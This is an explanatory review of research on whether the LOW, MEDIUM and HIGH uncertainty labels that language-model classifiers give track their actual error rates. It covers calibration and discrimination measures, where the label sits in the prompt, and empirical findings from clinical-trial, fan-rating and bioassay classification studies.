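# Do the LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH uncertainty labels of language-model classifiers track their error rates?

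## What does a LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH uncertainty label claim?

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that generate text, as classifiers. The model reads an item, such as a customer's message or a news article, and assigns it to one category from a fixed list. Some prompts (the written instructions to the model) also ask it to grade its uncertainty about that choice as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, and this grade is the item's uncertainty label. The idea goes back at least to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which gave "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples of confidence written as ordinary text. Researchers now call this verbalized confidence, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the grades low, medium and high as one of its forms.

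An uncertainty label adds only a few words to the output and needs no access to the inside of the model. If the model is often wrong on HIGH items and rarely wrong on LOW ones, a person can check the HIGH items by hand and accept the LOW ones unread.

### From prompt to error count

Most studies on this subject use models "zero-shot", meaning that the model gets a description of the task but no labelled examples. A typical prompt has few parts. The one in *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) describes the objective, explains the seven categories, and gives the sentence to classify and a machine-readable output format. The prompt in *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, contains only a text, a list of lettered options, and an instruction to answer with exactly one letter.

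Suppose the categories are billing, cancellation, delivery and technical fault, and the item is the message "I cancelled last week and you still took a payment." A model that has to state its uncertainty might return this invented reply:

```
{"uncertainty": "MEDIUM", "category": "billing"}
```

The format is JSON, plain text with named fields. Here the uncertainty comes before the category, though many prompts reverse the order. A program extracts the two values from the reply and compares the category with the gold label, which is the category counted as correct for that item, usually chosen by human annotators. If the annotator filed this message under cancellation, the reply is an error, even if "billing" looks sensible.

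Ambiguity of this kind is typical of classification. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) argue that uncertainty in question answering comes mainly from gaps in the model's knowledge, while in classification it is much more likely to come from the task itself. Much of the literature on verbalized confidence is about question answering, so its findings may not apply to classification.

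Error counts depend on how researchers treat replies that do not fit the required format. Cook and Song count an unreadable reply as a wrong answer and assume 100% confidence where they find no readable confidence, so a completely unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer given with full confidence. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, drop such replies from the analysis. The choice matters little with capable models, which rarely produce them. In Cook and Song's tests, the failure rate within the Gemma 4 family fell from 0.22% for the smallest version to 0.01% for the largest.

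Wrong gold labels can matter much more. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a standard benchmark for document classification and found that about 10.5% were mislabeled, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. At the overall rate, a sample of 1,000 items would contain about 105 wrong gold labels. A model that contradicts one of them may well be right, but its answer would be counted as an error, and as a confident error if the model gave it a LOW uncertainty label.

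### High uncertainty is low confidence

Some studies ask the model for its uncertainty and others for its confidence. HIGH uncertainty corresponds to low confidence and LOW uncertainty to high confidence, while MEDIUM is the middle grade on both scales. Tao and colleagues express uncertainty as 1 minus confidence, so an uncertainty of 0 is complete certainty and an uncertainty of 0.2 is a confidence of 0.8.

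In practice, labels are commonly worded as confidence. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether articles met the items of a reporting checklist. Each reply contained the criterion, a rationale, a decision of MET or NOT MET, and finally "Low", "Medium" or "High" confidence in that decision. "High" here is equivalent to a LOW uncertainty label.

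A single paper can use both wordings. In *Alvorada-Bench*, a test of twenty models on Brazilian university entrance exams, Godoy (2025) asked for a "confidence score" from 0 to 10 but reported the results as self-reported uncertainty, with levels 0 and 1 as the surest answers. A reader who interprets those levels by the prompt's wording will get the finding backwards. Converting between confidence and uncertainty also assumes that a model would mark the same items whichever word the prompt used, and arithmetic cannot establish that.

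### Three claims and one table

A label such as HIGH could make any of three claims about the item that carries it.

(a) The ordinal claim is that errors become more common from LOW to MEDIUM to HIGH.

(b) The numerical claim is that each level stands for a particular error rate, for instance that one LOW item in twenty is wrong.

(c) The practical claim is that the levels pick out enough of the errors to be useful to somebody.

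All three require the error rate by level, which is the share of items with a given uncertainty label whose predicted category differs from the gold label. An invented set of 1,000 items illustrates how it works.

| Uncertainty label | Items | Errors | Error rate by level | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 900 | 45 | 5% | 66% |
| MEDIUM | 90 | 18 | 20% | 26% |
| HIGH | 10 | 5 | 50% | 7% |
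| All | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% | 100% |

Claim (a) holds here, since the error rate rises from 5% at LOW to 20% at MEDIUM and 50% at HIGH. (In a real study, ten HIGH items would give only a rough estimate of the last figure.) Yet two thirds of the errors, 45 of 68, are under LOW. The error rate divides the errors at a level by the items at that level, while the last column divides them by all errors. Because the model labelled 900 items LOW, even a 5% error rate there produces more errors than the other two levels combined. A study that reports only one of these two measures is incomplete.

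### Attaching numbers to the words

Claim (b) goes further than the words do, because "LOW" specifies no error rate until someone assigns one, and researchers assign them differently. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) asked for no, low, medium, high or absolute confidence and scored the answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Cook and Song also used five grades, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", but scored them from 20% to 100%. The bottom grade therefore means a 0% chance of being right in the first study and a 20% chance in the second. The researchers chose these figures for ease of comparison rather than measuring them.

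*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three better-founded ways to assign a number, for looser phrases such as "I am not very sure": take values that human annotators gave to each expression, learn the values from a small set of items with known answers, or have another model interpret the phrase in context. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) notes that people read such phrases differently across domains and cultures, which is a weakness of any fixed dictionary of values. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models mostly put probability words in the same order as people do but do not share the human calibration of those words. This result concerns how models understand words and does not directly measure their errors, but it is a good reason to treat claims (a) and (b) separately.

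A label's error rate may also differ from one task to another. On a harder set of items, the error rate might be 30% for items labeled LOW and 70% for items labeled HIGH. Items labeled HIGH would still have the higher error rate, but the rates measured on the earlier task would not apply.

Once the levels have numbers, one can ask whether the numbers are right. This property is calibration: of the items to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts items into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

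ECE = sum over all bins of (items in the bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the mean, over individual items, of (stated probability of being right − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that both need only a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each item, so any labelled classification set will do. However, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses that the confidence has to be a number that represents a probability. If the model gives one of three words instead, the score depends on the numbers the researcher assigns to those words as well as on which word the model chose.

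### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well a signal assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. Its standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on order, it can be computed for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH labels without assigning them numbers.

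The 1,000 items allow 68 × 932 = 63,376 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty label in 20,025 pairs, or 32%, and the lower one in 3,555, or 6%. The remaining 39,796 pairs, or 63%, are ties, nearly all of them between two LOW items. Counting each tie as half a pair ranked correctly gives an AUROC of 0.63. This is modest given that the error rate rises tenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, because the labels cannot separate items that share a level. Cook and Song suspect the same cause in their own data, where five verbal grades discriminated less well than percentages.

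Assigning different numbers to the same labels shows how independent the measures are:

| Confidence assigned to LOW / MEDIUM / HIGH uncertainty | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 80% / 50% (the observed accuracies) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| 100% / 50% / 0% (evenly spaced) | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.63 |
| 93.2% for every item, ignoring the labels | 0 | 0.063 | 0.50 |

As the bottom row shows, a system that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has a perfect ECE, yet its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point in general terms. The Brier score penalises such a system, since only the true probabilities minimise it, but the penalty is slight here (0.063 against 0.060) because the labels separate only 100 of the 1,000 items from the rest.

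Real systems come close to that bottom row. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence stated by a small model that reads images with a confidence computed from the model's internals. The stated confidence hardly varied. On clean images, the two signals were indistinguishable on the usual plot of confidence against accuracy, but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the internal one 0.92. This gap supports a warning by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that verbalized confidence mixes two questions, whether a model has any internal signal of its own unreliability and whether it puts that signal accurately into words. A failure at either step can make a label useless.

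Cook and Song found a milder version of the same split in text classification. Averaged over nine models and five datasets, verbal grades given after the category had an ECE of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.636. Confidence from token probabilities, which the model's output layer assigns to the words of each category, had a worse ECE, 0.223, but a much better AUROC, 0.764 (for the plain sum of log-probabilities). Choosing between the two on ECE alone would therefore favor the verbal grades, which are worse at finding errors.

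### Enough errors to be useful

Claim (c) depends on what the user does with the labels. If a reviewer checks all 100 MEDIUM and HIGH items in the invented table, they find 23 errors, more than three times the 7 or so they would find in a random 100. But 45 errors remain among the 900 unchecked items, an error rate of 5%, compared with 6.8% for the whole set. That improvement may satisfy a firm that sorts customer messages, but probably not a hospital that screens reports for drug reactions.

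Farr and colleagues measure this by ranking all items from least to most confident and recording the share of all errors found as a reviewer works through the list. In one test, on stance detection, checking the least confident 20% of items found about half of the errors. The ranking came from the combined token probabilities of several models, so the result is a benchmark for verbal labels, not evidence that they work. Because the ranking is fine-grained, it also lets the reviewer stop at any point, an advantage no three-level label can have.

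With three levels, a reviewer who starts with the most uncertain items can stop after HIGH, at 10 items in the invented table, or after MEDIUM, at 100. A reviewer with time for 50 has no guidance from the labels on which MEDIUM items to check. Percentages can be nearly as coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different percentages on a dataset of film-review sentences, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A user could raise accuracy on the rest to 97.9% by setting aside 23.6% of the predictions, but had to set aside 39.7% to reach 98%, because there was no threshold in between.

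## How are models asked for the label, and does it matter whether it comes before the answer?

The prompt sets how many grades the model can choose from and where in the reply the uncertainty label goes. Its position determines what text the model can take into account when choosing the label. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and compute each token from the prompt and the part of the reply already written. Text that comes after the label therefore can't affect it.

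### Four places for the label

Take the customer's message from the earlier example. A prompt might open like this:

```
Assign the message to one category: billing, cancellation, delivery or technical fault.
Message: "I cancelled last week and you still took a payment."
```

The next line could ask for the label before the category:

```
State your uncertainty about the category as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Then give the category.
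```

When the label comes first, the model can base it on how difficult the message looks, for example whether it mentions both a cancellation and a payment, but not on a written answer such as "billing", which comes later. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence stated before reasoning and confidence stated after it as two different quantities. It describes the early one as the probability that the model will solve the prompt, before any particular answer exists.

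The label could still reflect the choice if the model has already computed the category internally. Whether it can do this depends on how the software picks tokens. If the software always takes the most probable token (a setting called temperature 0), the prompt and the label together determine the category, so the model could in principle compute it in advance. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same message may be classified as billing in one run and cancellation in the next, and a label written beforehand cannot depend on which category is drawn.

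The label can also influence the category. If the label comes first, the model computes the category from text that already includes a word such as HIGH, and might choose a different category than it would have without that word. Any effect on accuracy is probably small, since Cook and Song found that the way they asked for confidence rarely made a significant difference to accuracy.

The reverse order is more common:

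```
Give the category. Then state your uncertainty about it as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.
```

When the label comes after the answer, the model can use it to rate a particular choice. It can compare "billing" with the message and the three other categories, even if random sampling produced a category it would not usually pick.

A prompt can also ask for written reasoning before both fields, as the one for checking clinical trial articles did:

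```
Explain briefly which categories could apply. Then give the category, and last
your uncertainty about it as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.
```

The label can reflect that two categories fit if the explanation mentions it, but an explanation that argues only for billing gives the model a one-sided basis for the label. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives some evidence of this risk from multiple-choice questions. When models were asked to rate an answer, their calibration error was higher if they saw their own rationale with the answer letter than if they saw the letter alone. The prompt in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tries to counter one-sidedness by having the model reason, commit to an answer, and then name the shakiest step in its reasoning before stating its confidence.

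Finally, the program can store the category and ask for the label in a separate call:

```
You assigned this message to the category "billing".
State your uncertainty about that choice as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.
```

Asking for the label after the model has chosen a category keeps the request from influencing that choice. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) gives this reason for asking for a score from 0 to 100 only after the complete answer. Asking afterward also lets researchers substitute a category the model did not choose. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) used this to collect ratings for every possible answer to a question, including wrong ones.

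A second call costs more and does not reliably give a better label. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), models that read images were more overconfident when they rated an answer in a second step than when they gave answer and confidence together. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek Flash, one of two models given trivia questions, was underconfident in the second call. It answered 90.9% correctly, but its confidence averaged only 77.6%. Its AUROC was higher for confidence stated with the answer (0.956) than for the second call (0.920), while Claude Sonnet 5's was higher for the second call (0.959 against 0.937). Neither difference is reliable, because DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight.

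### Where the confidence comes from inside the model

Researchers can test whether a label written before the answer lacks information about that answer by looking for the information inside a model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations (the numbers it computes at each token) they could read and change. They showed the model a trivia question, its earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to classify its confidence in that answer without reasoning.

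The line break comes before the request, so if activations there already encode the model's confidence, the model must have computed it without being prompted for it. Otherwise, the model presumably computes its confidence only at the end of the prompt, where it has to write it down.

The team first tried steering the model, Gemma 3 27B, with a direction extracted from its activations that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. They pushed the activations along this direction at one position and one of the model's 62 layers at a time. Pushing at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Pushing at the final colon, just before the model writes its confidence, also worked, but in later layers, most strongly in 30 to 35. Pushing at the token just after the line break had no effect.

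To test whether steering works at the line break only because that position holds the content of the answer, the team copied the line-break activations from a question answered with low confidence into one answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions of similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift.

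Another experiment cut connections between positions in the text to trace how confidence reaches the model's stated rating. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed it in about 21%, and cutting the line break off from the answer changed it in about 20%. The confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the place where the model writes it.

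The position immediately before the answer is the most relevant to the order of fields. Steering there had no effect on the stated confidence. A linear read-out of the activations there accounted for about 20% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, compared with about 75% at the line break after the answer. Some of the relevant information is therefore present before the answer, but most of it appears only afterwards.

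This is a good reason to expect a weaker label when the label comes first, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test that order, since they always asked for confidence after a fixed answer. A prompt that asks for the label first could make the model compute an estimate that it doesn't need when the answer comes first. They also used trivia questions, which can have almost any answer. A classification prompt lists every candidate, so the model can compare them all before it writes a word.

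In the same study, six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities. But it was no better at predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

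### Before the answer against after it

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) directly compared confidence stated before and after answering, using percentages and question-answering problems from nine datasets in three domains. Each of seven models first estimated its chance of solving a problem, under instructions not to solve it. It then received the problem again and answered it, and in a third step estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of the percentages stated before and after the answer; the last row averages Kale's results for five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

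| Model | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Five open models | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

Confidence stated after the answer distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than confidence stated before it in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and domain. The median gain was only 0.04, less than the usual variation between repeated runs, so most of the individual gains are weak evidence, but their consistent direction is more convincing. The expected calibration error also fell in 19 of the 21 combinations. Calibration could have worsened instead, because Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing an answer inflated a model's confidence in it.

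In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's early estimates were uninformative (0.50) and its later ones were good (0.79). In logic, its early estimates were better than its later ones. Kale attributes the large gains in mathematics to information that emerges during answering and is not in the question alone. That explanation fits Claude's mathematics result, but the five open models gained least in mathematics and most in factual recall.

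The logic domain is also the closest to classification, since two of its three datasets have a fixed set of possible answers, either yes and no or a list of options. Apart from Claude's reversal, the gains there ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. If they carry over to classifiers, asking for the label first works slightly worse than asking for it after the answer.

In Kale's experiment, the early prompt told the model to think about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and possible failures, but the later prompt did not, so the wording changed along with the timing. Each estimate also came from its own call, so the experiment cannot show whether a label at the start of a reply changes the answer that follows it. A study could avoid both problems by putting LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH at the start of the reply in one condition and at the end in another, with the same classification items and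 wording, but such studies seem to be lacking.

Results from early estimates alone are less encouraging. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, tested models on 150 exam questions with five options each. In a prompt separate from the one for answering, they asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 how likely it was to give an accurate and relevant response. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the rating had no correlation with accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was weakly negative, so higher ratings went with slightly more errors.

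The questions differed in difficulty, and this showed in the models' answers but not in their stated ratings. When Hanss and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, the consistency of its answers correlated with accuracy at 0.34 for GPT-3.5, 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. The order of rating and answer may not be why the ratings did not reflect difficulty, because the study had no condition in which the models rated an answer they had already given. All three models are also old, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o made only 24 and 19 errors on their first attempt, too few to reveal a weak relationship.

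### Why the order may matter less than expected

A label written after the category has an advantage only if the model makes use of the category. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take their answer into account when stating confidence, using eleven models and open-ended questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more the confidence differed between groups than within a group. For verbalized confidence, the difference averaged 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about people, places and other entities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gave two incompatible answers to a question would thus typically state almost the same confidence in both. The difference was larger, at 0.18 and 0.25, when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was true and used the probability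 of the word "true" as the confidence.

A model may need information about its answer to state high confidence, yet still be poor at distinguishing a right answer from a plausible wrong one. That could reconcile Xia and colleagues' result with that of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest class when they replaced the answer's activations with averages. Their intervention removed the answer altogether, while Xia and colleagues compared answers that the model had itself produced and that were presumably all plausible to it.

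If the stated confidence depends mostly on the question, moving it ahead of the answer loses little. An estimate based on the question alone is not necessarily poor, either. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a random difficulty and built an estimator that used the exact difficulty but ignored the answer. Its AUROC was 0.83, higher than any of Kale's models achieved with either kind of estimate. Real models do not have access to the exact difficulty, so this result shows only that a label written first could be informative.

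Models may already hold some of the information that their early confidence statements lack. Kale trained linear classifiers on the open models' activations to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the percentages the models stated at the same point. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence at the start of the reply, and rewards it when that confidence matches how often it answers the question correctly over several attempts. This target suits a label that comes before the category, but an ordinary prompt involves no such training.

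### What the levels mean

A prompt may define LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH or leave them unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues defined ten classes by probability, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and printed the range next to each name. With these classes, Gemma 3 27B reached an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 on 7,858 trivia questions, of which it answered 77.4% correctly. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had a better ECE, 0.06, but a worse AUROC, 0.65.

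For a three-level label, a definition of this kind might read:

```
LOW: less than a 5% chance that the category is wrong
MEDIUM: a 5% to 25% chance
HIGH: more than a 25% chance
```

Definitions can also describe the item, such as "HIGH: at least two categories fit the message equally well". This matches the kind of uncertainty that Cook and Song consider typical of classification, and it gives the model something to look for in the text. It does not include an error rate, so the user has to measure one. The probability ranges do include one, which makes them easier to check, but a model told that a label means a 5% chance of error will not necessarily be wrong in 5% of the cases it gives that label. The Gemma results come from a prompt that included the ranges, so they cannot show how much the definitions helped.

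It seems to matter little whether the model grades itself in words or numbers, provided there are enough grades. When the team asked Gemma for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of one of the ten classes, the ECE was 0.16 and the AUROC 0.73. With a single digit from 0 to 9 and a much shorter prompt, they were 0.17 and 0.68. The sets of questions were not identical, so differences this small may not be meaningful. Cook and Song found that words did worse than numbers in classification, but with a scale of only five grades. Three levels produce even more ties, at least if the model would otherwise have spread its answers over a finer scale.

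Confidence words that come without numeric ranges must be converted to numbers before anyone can compute an expected calibration error (ECE). *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns 0 to "very low", 0.3 to "low", 0.45 to "somewhat low", 0.5 to "medium", 0.65 to "somewhat high", 0.7 to "high" and 1 to "very high".

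The steps are uneven, rising by 0.05 from "somewhat high" to "high" and by 0.3 from "high" to "very high". The values follow an earlier paper's scale rather than observed error rates. Abbasli and colleagues describe that scale as having 14 levels, but their table has seven.

In the invented set of 1,000 items, 95% of the items labelled LOW uncertainty were correct, but this table would give them a score of 0.7, making the model look badly underconfident. With the table's scores of 0.5 for MEDIUM and 0.3 for HIGH uncertainty, the ECE of the whole set is 0.254, compared with 0.077 for the evenly spaced values used earlier. Abbasli and colleagues reduce the problem by using items with known answers to rescale the scores afterwards.

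### Asking the same thing in other words

If a label describes the item, a harmless change to the prompt should not change the label. Many tests of this are hard to interpret because, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) observes, changing the prompt usually changes the answer too. Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They took 100 trivia questions, dropped one whose correct answer was disputed, and used reworded prompts to ask two models to rate their existing answers again.

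One new prompt paraphrased the request for a probability of being correct. The other asked for the probability of being incorrect, which was then subtracted from 1. The scores differed from the original ratings by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Four to nine of the 99 answers (4% to 9%) crossed a threshold of 0.8 merely because of the wording.

| Model | New wording | Average change | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
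|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% |

The prompt about being incorrect is a rare test of whether asking for uncertainty flags the same items as asking for confidence. It mostly does, since at least 93 of the 99 answers stayed on the same side of the threshold, and the reversal was no more disruptive overall than an ordinary paraphrase. Rewording did not consistently improve or worsen discrimination. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both new prompts lowered Claude Sonnet 5's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

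Stated confidence looks steadier in other studies. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two equivalent confidence instructions on 100 queries, and the resulting scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Even with correlations this high, many answers could cross a threshold. If a new wording lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but every answer between 0.8 and 0.9 would drop below a threshold of 0.8. Xia and colleagues also report that rewording barely affects verbalized confidence, but they varied the instruction to answer the question ("answer the question", "provide an answer to the question"), not the request for confidence.

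A three-level label has two thresholds, one between LOW and MEDIUM and one between MEDIUM and HIGH. A small shift caused by rewording the prompt can move an item near either threshold to a different level. An error rate measured for HIGH items therefore applies only to the prompt used, and even a light edit to that prompt is a reason to measure it again.

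## Do errors become more common from LOW to MEDIUM to HIGH?

In most studies that allow a comparison, answers the model labels less confident are wrong more often. However, most studies compare only two levels because models rarely use all three, and no published error count seems to come from a prompt that asks for the level before the category. The studies in this section all asked for confidence rather than uncertainty, so their "High" means LOW uncertainty and their "Low" means HIGH uncertainty.

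### Errors on three-level scales

Srinivasan and colleagues collected by far the largest set of three-level labels. They used GPT-4o-mini to check reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a standard checklist for the contents of such reports. For each criterion, the model received the whole article, chose MET or NOT MET, and then stated its confidence. It made 886,788 judgments on 21,041 articles: 804,593 with High confidence, 82,195 with Medium and none with Low.

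The gold labels come from a much smaller collection of 50 articles. On these, 8% of the High-confidence judgments were wrong, compared with 19% of all judgments. The researchers compared High and Medium confidence by macro F1 instead of error rate, and found 0.95 for High and 0.31 for Medium.

High-confidence judgments made up 90.7% of the judgments on the 21,041 articles, but a smaller share on the 50 articles. There, the model got 81% of all its judgments right and 92% of its High-confidence ones, so the High-confidence share was at most 0.81 ÷ 0.92 = 88%, and lower if any Medium judgments were right. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the 90.7% share with the 8% error rate for High-confidence judgments as if they described the same articles.

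The F1 scores don't give an error rate either. F1 combines precision (the share of MET decisions that are right) with recall (the share of criteria truly met that the model finds), and it ignores correct NOT MET decisions. Suppose that 20 of 100 Medium judgments concern criteria that the article meets, and that the model answers MET ten times and is right in five of them. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33, close to the published 0.31. But the model makes only 20 errors (five false METs and 15 missed ones), an error rate of 20%.

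The error rate at Medium confidence must be above 19%, because the overall rate of 19% is a weighted average of the rates at High and Medium, and the High rate is 8%. The Medium rate would be 63% if 80% of the judgments on the 50 articles had High confidence, and 45% if 70% did, both much higher than the High rate.

Srinivasan and colleagues then discarded the Medium judgments and based their analysis of the 21,041 articles on the High ones. A check by human reviewers suggests that at least 10% of the High judgments are wrong, if partially correct decisions count as errors and the 70 articles checked are typical of the whole collection. The reviewers rated 2,210 of the model's decisions on those articles and found 81.2% correct, 10.4% partially correct and 8.3% incorrect, so 18.8% were not fully correct. Only 9.3% of all judgments had Medium confidence, so even if every one of them was wrong,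 High-confidence errors would make up the other 9.5 percentage points.

In the other large study, *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), GPT-4.1 read what baseball fans wrote about a day at the stadium and predicted the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given. It replied with the rating, then High, Medium or Low confidence, then a short summary of the evidence. The prompt defined High as an explicit rating or very clear sentiment, Medium as mixed or limited cues, and Low as weak or ambiguous ones. It also allowed the model to give no rating, which happened in 20 to 25 cases per run.

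| Stated confidence | Responses | Predicted rating not exactly right | Predicted rating off by more than one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (LOW uncertainty) | 6,166 | 49.6% | 18.5% |
| Medium | 4,262 | 83.9% | 52.7% |
| Low (HIGH uncertainty) | 0 | | |

Chance cannot explain the difference, because there are thousands of responses at each level. The model used Medium for 41% of the responses, so they are spread more evenly across the levels than in the study of clinical trials. Even so, these counts give an AUROC of only 0.68 for exact ratings and 0.69 if a rating within one point counts as right. Predicting an eleven-point rating is also not a typical classification task, because the categories have an order and a prediction of 9 is nearly right if the fan gave a 10.

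Some models did report low confidence in an October 2026 study. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify descriptions of bioassays, which measure the effect of a substance on a biological system. In one task, the models identified the format of the assay, for example whether it used cells or whole organisms. In the other, they identified the physical method of detection, such as fluorescence. The models also stated low, medium or high confidence and cited evidence from the description. The reference categories came from existing databases, and the researchers call them "silver labels" because they are not reliable enough to be a gold standard.

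On the format task, with 1,097 assays, high-confidence predictions disagreed with the silver label in at most 5% of cases. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B used medium, and their medium predictions disagreed in 33% and 100% of cases, respectively. The 100% figure must rest on few items, because GPT-OSS 20B had only about 48 disagreements in total. The other five models used only high and low, the opposite of what GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 did in the two larger studies.

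The models spread their confidence more widely on the detection task, which had 308 assays. Disagreement was at most 10% at high confidence and higher at medium and low. This supports the claim that errors become more common as confidence falls, on a task much closer to ordinary classification than predicting a rating is. It remains unclear whether disagreement is higher at low confidence than at medium within a single model, because most of the models never used both labels.

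### Finer scales and weaker results

An older study shows that confidence words from weaker models can be of little use for finding errors. In 2024, Farr and colleagues tested five such words, from "no" to "absolute", on three social science tasks: classifying the stance of tweets, the political ideology of book passages, and the framing of news headlines about gun violence. They did not publish an error rate for each word, but they ranked the items from least to most confident and plotted the share of errors found against the share of items checked. The area under this curve is 50 (out of 100) if the order is random.

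The table gives the average area over the three tasks. The last two rows use token probabilities, either the probability of the chosen category or the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely categories.

| Signal | GPT-4o | Flan UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five confidence words | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Percentage from 0 to 100 | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Probability of the chosen category | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
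| Gap between the top two categories | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 |

For Flan UL2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the words LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH were barely better than a random order at predicting errors, and for Flan on headlines they were no better (50.1). The gap in probability between the top two categories did predict errors for all three models, so the models' output probabilities contained information about errors that their choice of words did not reflect.

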